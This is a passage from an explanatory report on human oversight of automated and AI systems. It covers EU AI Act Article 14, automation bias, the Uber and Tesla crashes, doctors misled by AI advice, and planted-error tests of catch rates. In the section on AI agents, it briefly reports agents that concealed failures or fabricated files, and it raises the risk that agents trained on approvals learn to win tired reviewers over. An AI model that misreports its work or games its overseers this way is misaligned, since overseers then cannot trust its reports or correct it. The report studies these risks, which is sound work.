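The clause requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, which is weaker than a duty to reduce it. A provider could try to comply by putting a warning in the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because the article also requires oversight to be effective, and they think providers must check whether their measures work. Their interpretation seems better, since an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong dose at the end of a long shift.

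Many causes of the bias are also outside the provider's control. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer controls how many cases each person handles and how tired they get. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to choose competent people should include making them aware of the bias. The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This makes the separate duty to choose competent overseers more important.

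Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong approval doesn't show bias, since a careful person could have made the same mistake. Investigators would need to examine many decisions or run an experiment that re-created the working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A doctor who approved hundreds of doses within two seconds each would be fairly easy to criticise.

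Some kinds of error also have no agreed definition. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring system treats it as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no discrimination. It is hard to set a catch rate for unfairness when people can't agree which decisions were unfair, whereas a nose-down command during a normal climb is clearly wrong.

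Warnings about automation bias could also make people reject good advice, and people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. A test that counts only the errors overseers catch would reward someone who rejected everything, so it should also count the correct outputs they reject.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as researchers learn more. They acknowledge that testing every oversight arrangement by experiment would be costly, and doubt the EU will demand it.

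### Checklists or experiments

Companies will depend heavily on those standards, because a company that follows an official EU harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 for companies whose AI is in products covered by other safety laws.

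Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

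The original MAX would have done well on parts of such a checklist, because its pilots had trained for a runaway stabilizer and had two cutout switches within reach. An experiment that fed in a false angle-of-attack reading and let MCAS activate repeatedly, with the stick shaker going, would have been much more likely to expose the problem.

Experiments are expensive, though, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge their limits. Results from one setting may not apply to another, it is unclear how often companies should repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff, and small businesses may lack the expertise to run them. The researchers suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, companies could justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best available.

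Human oversight is easier to test in many AI systems than in aviation, because a simulator session tests a crew on only a few faults, while a person who reviews doses or benefit claims makes many similar decisions every day. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs during testing and training. Suppose a hospital includes 100 wrong doses in such a test and its doctors catch 80. If the errors are independent, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. A test of this size could not confirm that doctors miss only one error in 10,000, but this result would be enough to reject a safety case that relied on them to catch nearly everything.

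The test has to produce errors the way real faults do. A wrong dose next to correct blood readings is easier to spot than one that follows from a false reading. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar defect. Doctors who know they are in a test may also be more alert than usual.

### Other laws

Langer and colleagues report that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in decisions that use AI, though in less specific terms than Article 14. Less specific rules are no easier to test, so the problem extends beyond Europe.

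The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much the final decision depended on an automated score, even if a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. In this respect the GDPR may be better than the AI Act at exposing a reviewer who always agrees with the machine.

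### Can an oversight rule make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are generally unable to do what human oversight policies ask of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, without improving the algorithm. The official may also be blamed for the algorithm's mistakes.

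Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review the case before the agency adopted the system. As the NTSB wanted for aircraft, this puts the burden of proof on those who rely on a person as a backstop. The proposal may be harder to apply to private companies, which do not usually need public approval to buy software.

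Explaining a system's decisions to the overseer may not solve the problem. Corrêa and colleagues cite Green for the finding that explanations can increase people's trust in a malfunctioning system. They note that the Act treats transparency as helpful to oversight without considering this effect.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that oversight is only one requirement among several. High-risk systems must also meet rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14(2) emphasizes the risks that remain after the provider has applied those other rules. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says oversight is not meant to be a catchall.

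People can also do more than catch faults. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who allows a student with poor marks more time after learning that the student has been caring for siblings. An assessment system might have calculated the marks correctly without knowing this. A reviewer who misses many technical errors can still be worth having, and can give the affected person someone to hold responsible.

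This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human oversight, but it answers Green only if the other requirements would keep the system acceptably safe when the overseer fails. The MAX also had to meet many requirements besides the one about pilots, but the response expected from pilots influenced how strictly Boeing applied them. Article 14 does not prevent an AI provider from accepting a less accurate system on the grounds that a person will check its output.

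A provider could address this by estimating the harm with and without the overseer. If the insulin pump has a fixed maximum dose that the AI system cannot exceed, a doctor who misses a false reading may leave the patient unwell. Without that limit, the same mistake could kill the patient, so the doctor has to catch a far higher share of false readings.

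## What happened when drivers were the backstop for automated cars?

Several carmakers sell systems that steer, accelerate and brake but require the driver to keep watching and take over when something goes wrong. The driver is the backstop, as the MAX pilots were, but can be anyone with a licence.

### Who has to notice the fault

Engineers sort automated cars into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 count as driver assistance, and the driver must supervise the car at all times. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car both controls its speed and keeps its lane. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering, is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system handles the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 3 car may still prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 car must reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition by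 itself, for example by stopping safely when its software fails.

A car intended for Level 4 still needs a backstop while its software is unfinished. On the evening of 18 March 2018, such a car, which Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. The timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

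| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
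| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The software had detected her in good time but never recognized that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators for such pedestrians, so the company had foreseen the hazard and left the operator to handle it.

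Uber limited automatic braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this wait began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact, when a car at 40 mph is about 12 feet away, which was too late for her to prevent the collision.

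Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a separate track test with the same model, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed greatly.

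The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

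As on the MAX, the operator's mistake does not mean the arrangement was safe. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

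### How long drivers take to resume control

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found a similar average, about three seconds, in earlier experiments, most of which involved some urgency. In their own simulator study, 26 drivers took back control when nothing was wrong, and took between about 2 and 26 seconds. They were slower when they had been busy with another task.

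Some of the 26 seconds may reflect drivers who saw no reason to hurry. But a car maker has to plan for slow drivers, just as an aircraft maker has to plan for slow crews. A driver who has taken the wheel also still has to see what is wrong and choose between braking and steering.

These experiments timed drivers from the moment of the takeover request. In Tempe the request came too late to matter, and a Level 2 car may make no request at all if its software has not detected a truck. A driver whose cruise control surges can feel the car speed up, but a car that has missed a hazard keeps driving smoothly, so the driver has to be looking at the road already.

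### What the regulator found about Tesla drivers

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

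Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention, and the drivers who crashed had passed its checks. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes an earlier set of 11 crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Checking for hands on the wheel is easy, but it doesn't show much about where the driver is looking.

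Autopilot also made it awkward for drivers to help steer. If a driver steered a little by hand, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off, whereas other makers' systems paused and resumed. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept running, and 43 of these crashes happened within five seconds. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely.

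This evidence can't show how often drivers fail, because it leaves out every case in which a driver braked in time. It is also unclear whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. Tesla bases its published crash rates largely on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. The findings do show that drivers in these crashes were often inattentive and that Tesla's checks had not prevented it.

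### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, to update their software. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

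Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested cars with the camera obscured, it could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

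By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on almost 99% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about the remedy.

The agency is now investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also requires the driver's constant attention. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation covering 3.2 million cars, to examine whether the system detects when glare or dust has degraded its cameras and warns the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash that October in which a Tesla entered a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep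 with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from partly redacted federal filings. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash.

### The Florida verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was injured.

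In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

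Tesla has appealed. Curley (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that the company argues McGee's recklessness caused the crash and the car had no defect. The plaintiffs reply that the name and marketing of Autopilot misled him about how safe it was. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla. So has the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. That objection has some force, since juries are poorly suited to setting technical standards. But NHTSA has no binding standard for how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver, which leaves much of the question to juries.

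### Cars with no driver to blame

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote staff who can respond to a car's requests for guidance, for instance on how to get around a blocked lane. The car drives itself and has to avoid collisions without their help. This division of work is sensible because nobody could reliably prevent a crash over a phone connection with two seconds' notice.

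A driverless car does not depend on a driver paying attention, but its software can still make mistakes. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing Waymo's recall of about 2,900 cars because the cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). An attentive person in the driver's seat might have stopped some of those cars. But Waymo cannot tell the regulator that a driver should have braked.

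Tesla is now in the same position with its Cybercab, which it put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. That day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. Dobbe (2022) summarises the idea in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that frontline operators take the blame for wider failures "over which they have little or no control".

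In 2019 a county prosecutor decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal crash in Tempe. Arizona prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family. It resumed testing nine months after the crash, with two operators in each car, live monitoring of their attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

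But she had more control than Elish's idea implies. She had a working brake and enough time to use it, and she chose to watch a show. She did not control how much depended on her, because Uber had removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic braking and held back its own. I think she deserved some of the blame, but I also think that convicting only her gives a misleading picture of why the pedestrian died.

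Tesla's record fits less well. After a driver died in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the company stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The NTSB accepted that the driver had made mistakes but found that Autopilot's design had allowed him to rely on it too much. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver but a third to Tesla, which it ordered to pay very large damages. If the verdict survives the appeal, it will be evidence that courts can look beyond the driver when assigning responsibility.

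### The makers' reply

Tesla argues in its defence that it clearly tells drivers to stay attentive, and that no one should need to be told not to look for a phone at 62 mph. Uber also banned phone use, and required its operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. People also drive distractedly in cars with no automation, so some of these crashes might have happened anyway.

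This is a good argument about who is to blame but a weak one about safety, because a safety case needs evidence of what drivers will do, not just instructions on what they should do. NHTSA described the misuse as foreseeable. The product's name also works against the instruction. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that "Autopilot" suggests more capability than the system has, and NHTSA made the same criticism.

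The MAX pilots have a much better excuse than the drivers. They were professionals paying close attention, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. The drivers knew the system needed supervision, and most of the hazards would have been obvious to anyone looking. Better information would therefore have helped the pilots more than it would help drivers, who mainly need a system that checks whether they are looking ahead, refuses to operate on unsuitable roads and brakes on its own.

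Uber and Tesla also had far better evidence about their human backstops than Boeing did. Boeing had a few simulator sessions, whereas Uber had video of its operators at work and Tesla had logs from crashes on public roads. Uber's supervisors could have watched the recording and seen that an operator spent a third of a trip looking down.

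## How often do people catch the errors of AI systems, and what helps?

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch. Researchers have begun to measure how people respond to AI errors, mostly by studying doctors, because it is easy to give them cases with known answers and add wrong advice. The doctors often followed the wrong advice, sometimes after getting the answer right on their own.

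### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources it cited supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

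The whole gain came from questions that CORA got right. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the physicians had the right answer 48 times before they saw CORA's answer and only 31 times, about a third, afterwards.

The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, plausible citations, which people expect to make an AI system easier to check, were associated here with physicians abandoning correct answers.

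Earlier experiments found similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of a system in clinical use, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in practice.

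An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a British study of ten breast-screening readers, also described by Sánchez, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. As with drivers whose car has not detected a truck, people take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

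Two recent pathology studies report low percentages for experts accepting AI errors, but both percentages include the cases in which the AI was right. A catch rate has to count only the cases in which it was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, pathologists adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in only 0.2% of observations. If the AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* was wrong in 10% of the 560 assessments, the experts gave up a correct judgement in 38 of those 56, or 68%. If it was wrong in 30%, they did so in 38 of 168, or 23%.

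A doctor who misses many of an AI system's errors can still do better with it than without it, if the system is usually right. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers. But it is dangerous to count on doctors to catch the errors the system does make.

### Why an AI agent is harder to review

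The physicians using CORA had one answer to judge and had already thought about the question. An AI agent instead carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and making payments, with little direction in between. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain why this is harder to oversee. Two of them work at the AI company Hugging Face and the third at the research institute Data & Society.

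Someone overseeing an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses, the instructions it gives them and the results. The agent produces all of this faster than a person can read it, and some of it changes or disappears. Even finished work can overwhelm a reviewer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a sample solution for comparison, which someone overseeing an agent may not have.

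An early mistake can also spread through later steps, and the agent's account of its work may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or fabricated files. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary therefore relies on the system under review, much as the MAX pilots relied partly on instrument readings that the faulty vane had corrupted.

Reviewers also become less familiar with the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of experienced software developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time but fail when the plan or the tests are wrong. As developers write less code, they find it harder to spot and fix even simple problems.

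Many AI agents ask for permission before certain actions. This causes approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose a car's cruise control asked the driver to confirm every change of speed. After a few hundred sensible requests, the driver would probably press "yes" without looking at the speedometer. Users of agents also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to approve the work without checking it carefully.

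### What approval rates can show

Developers can record how often users approve, refuse or interrupt their agents, but they can learn little from these records about how many errors users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are harmful. A user who refuses only those five has an approval rate of 99.5%, which is barely different from the 100% of a user who approves every request without reading it.

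Refusals and interruptions are just as ambiguous, because a user may stop an agent to prevent harm or change the instructions, or because it is slow. Interruptions could rise because users have become more watchful or because the agent has become worse.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes over time, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. These are reasonable warning signs, although reviewers also get faster with experience. They acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on it.

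They also worry about developers training agents on these approvals. A tired reviewer may accept any confident explanation that is easy to skim, and training would then reward the agent for producing more of them. This feedback loop is plausible, but they raise it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

### Does overseeing AI erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a good overseer needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that long use of AI weakens all three, so people will get worse at overseeing agents the more they do it. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents.

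The evidence mostly concerns the middle step. It includes a small study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and personal accounts from people who supervise coding agents. These are grounds for concern, but brain connectivity while writing an essay is very different from the ability to notice a harmful command. The position paper does not measure whether people who have overseen agents for months catch fewer errors than they did at the start.

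Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

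Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives reasons why this may not be a loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, the patients differed before and after it arrived, and the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. However, a larger share of the patients were men after the AI arrived, and men are more likely to have adenomas. Detection should therefore have risen a little, which makes the result more convincing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

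*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no such drop. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

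The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish doctors' detection of advanced adenomas did not change. If AI makes doctors less alert to very small growths, only the Polish study was likely to detect it. For now, skill loss after a few months of AI use is possible and worth monitoring, but the evidence is too mixed to establish it.

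Colonoscopy also differs from overseeing an agent because the doctor still steers the instrument and looks at every image, while an overseer may do none of the work. Overseers' skills might therefore fade faster, but these studies cannot show whether they do.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues list about 20 remedies and recommend combining them. They did not test any of the remedies and call on other researchers to do so.

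One remedy is to ask for approval less often. If a person has half an hour a day for reviews, 100 requests get 18 seconds each and 10 requests get three minutes. The developer could let an agent work freely within set limits, show a finished batch of changes together and require approval only for consequential steps. This allows time for careful review but does not guarantee it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts switched to wrong advice in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, although time pressure made their errors larger. With fewer approval points, an error in an unreviewed step can also go further before anyone sees it, so the developer has to know which steps are dangerous.

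Another remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should stop them from anchoring on its answer, and it leaves a record of when they changed their minds. But the physicians in the CORA study did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. So the order may matter less than expected. When people oversee an agent, working out every step independently also means doing much of the agent's job, so this remedy makes more sense for a few large decisions.

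Teaching people about AI has not been enough on its own. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. For some, the AI's suggestions contained serious errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, though this was optional, and those who got flawed advice scored significantly lower. All participants had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

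Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the work with AI and without it. This fits the old finding that people watch poorly for long stretches, but Mitchell and colleagues only propose rotation and report no trial of its effect on how many errors people catch. A drawback is that a new reviewer has to work out what the agent has been doing, as the Lion Air first officer had to work out what was happening when he took over from the captain.

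Regular practice without AI should help people keep the skill they need to judge its work, but a little practice may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it, and their unaided detection still fell. The Norwegian trial found no clear loss of unaided performance. An organisation that adopts regular practice should also measure unaided performance regularly, to check whether the practice is working and whether it is needed.

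### Estimating a catch rate from planted errors

Planting errors for overseers to find is the remedy that directly measures how many they catch. The Spanish guide to Article 14 recommends planted errors for testing and training, and an organisation can also add them to everyday work. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of threats into baggage X-rays.

Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers, and an employee approves each payment. The agent proposes 2,000 payments in a month. The company adds 40 wrong ones that won't go through even if the employee approves them. Half are obvious, such as an amount that does not match the invoice. The other half are subtle, such as a changed bank account with a believable explanation.

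| Planted error | Added | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Subtle | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

The company can now estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the employee also refused 12 payments that turned out to be real errors. If the employee catches 75% of real errors too, there were about 16 (12 ÷ 0.75), and about four got through. The ends of the interval give a range of two to eight, which would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the 12.

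The estimate depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. If the real errors were all subtle, there were about 22 (12 ÷ 0.55), and about ten got through. The company should report the two rates separately, because the overall 75% depends on its having planted equal numbers of each kind. It should also count the correct payments that the employee refused.

Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 290 planted errors. Added to 2,000 payments, they would make up about one in eight, and an employee who sees errors that often will probably watch more closely than one who sees them once a month. It is better to plant a few every month, combine the results and look for a decline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This would be fairer than punishing people for them, which would give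 people a reason to refuse anything doubtful.

### Making errors easier to undo

A company can also rely less on the catch rate. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments and the employee catches 75. If the company holds every payment for a day and finds 20 of the other 25 in a second check, only five go through. To achieve that through approval alone, the employee would have to catch 95%.

No experiment is needed to show that this helps when the second check works. But someone or something still has to notice the error before the day is over, and the second check should not rely on the same information as the first. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone. For those, the company can set a limit that the agent cannot exceed, as Boeing eventually did for MCAS, or bar the agent from taking them.

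### Air traffic control as a test case

Most of these remedies concern one person approving one system's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs before they cause harm. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and those in the compliance layer check that everyone follows the rules.

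The systemic layer deals with errors that no individual reviewer can see. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who saw one alert at a time could not have known these error rates.

The framework also lists what a person needs to catch an error. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to act, and an action that still works in the time left.

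Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to air traffic control, where AI can predict the paths of aircraft, warn of collisions and suggest new routes. If a wrong wind estimate leads the AI to predict that two aircraft will pass safely when they will not, the controller can still get independent information from radar, which shows where the aircraft are, and from the pilots. The doctor with the faulty insulin pump in the Spanish guide had no such source. The controller also has the authority to override the AI and can order a change of course.

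Noticing the error is harder because it produces no warning. The case description lists heavy workload and unclear responsibility between controllers and their supervisors as ways oversight could fail. According to the description, controllers will also no longer have to work out flight paths in their heads. This helps on most days, but they would need that skill to see that a predicted path is wrong. If a controller notices 20 minutes ahead, a small change of course is enough, but two minutes ahead, both the controller and the pilots have to act quickly.

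If the AI keeps using bad wind estimates, the systemic layer has the best chance of catching the problem. Gaube and colleagues suggest logging the wind figures and other intermediate steps behind each prediction so that engineers can trace the cause of any error. Supervisors would compare reports from controllers in different sectors, who might each have seen the problem only once.

The case is a filled-in template and contains no measurements. Its main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents, although it also logs errors that cause no incident. New software often has to run in a simulator for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. An incident-free run could mean that the controllers caught every wrong prediction or that there were none to catch. Planting wrong predictions in the simulator, with normal traffic and no advance notice, would show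 which it was.

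## Can a person override an AI system that the person does not understand?

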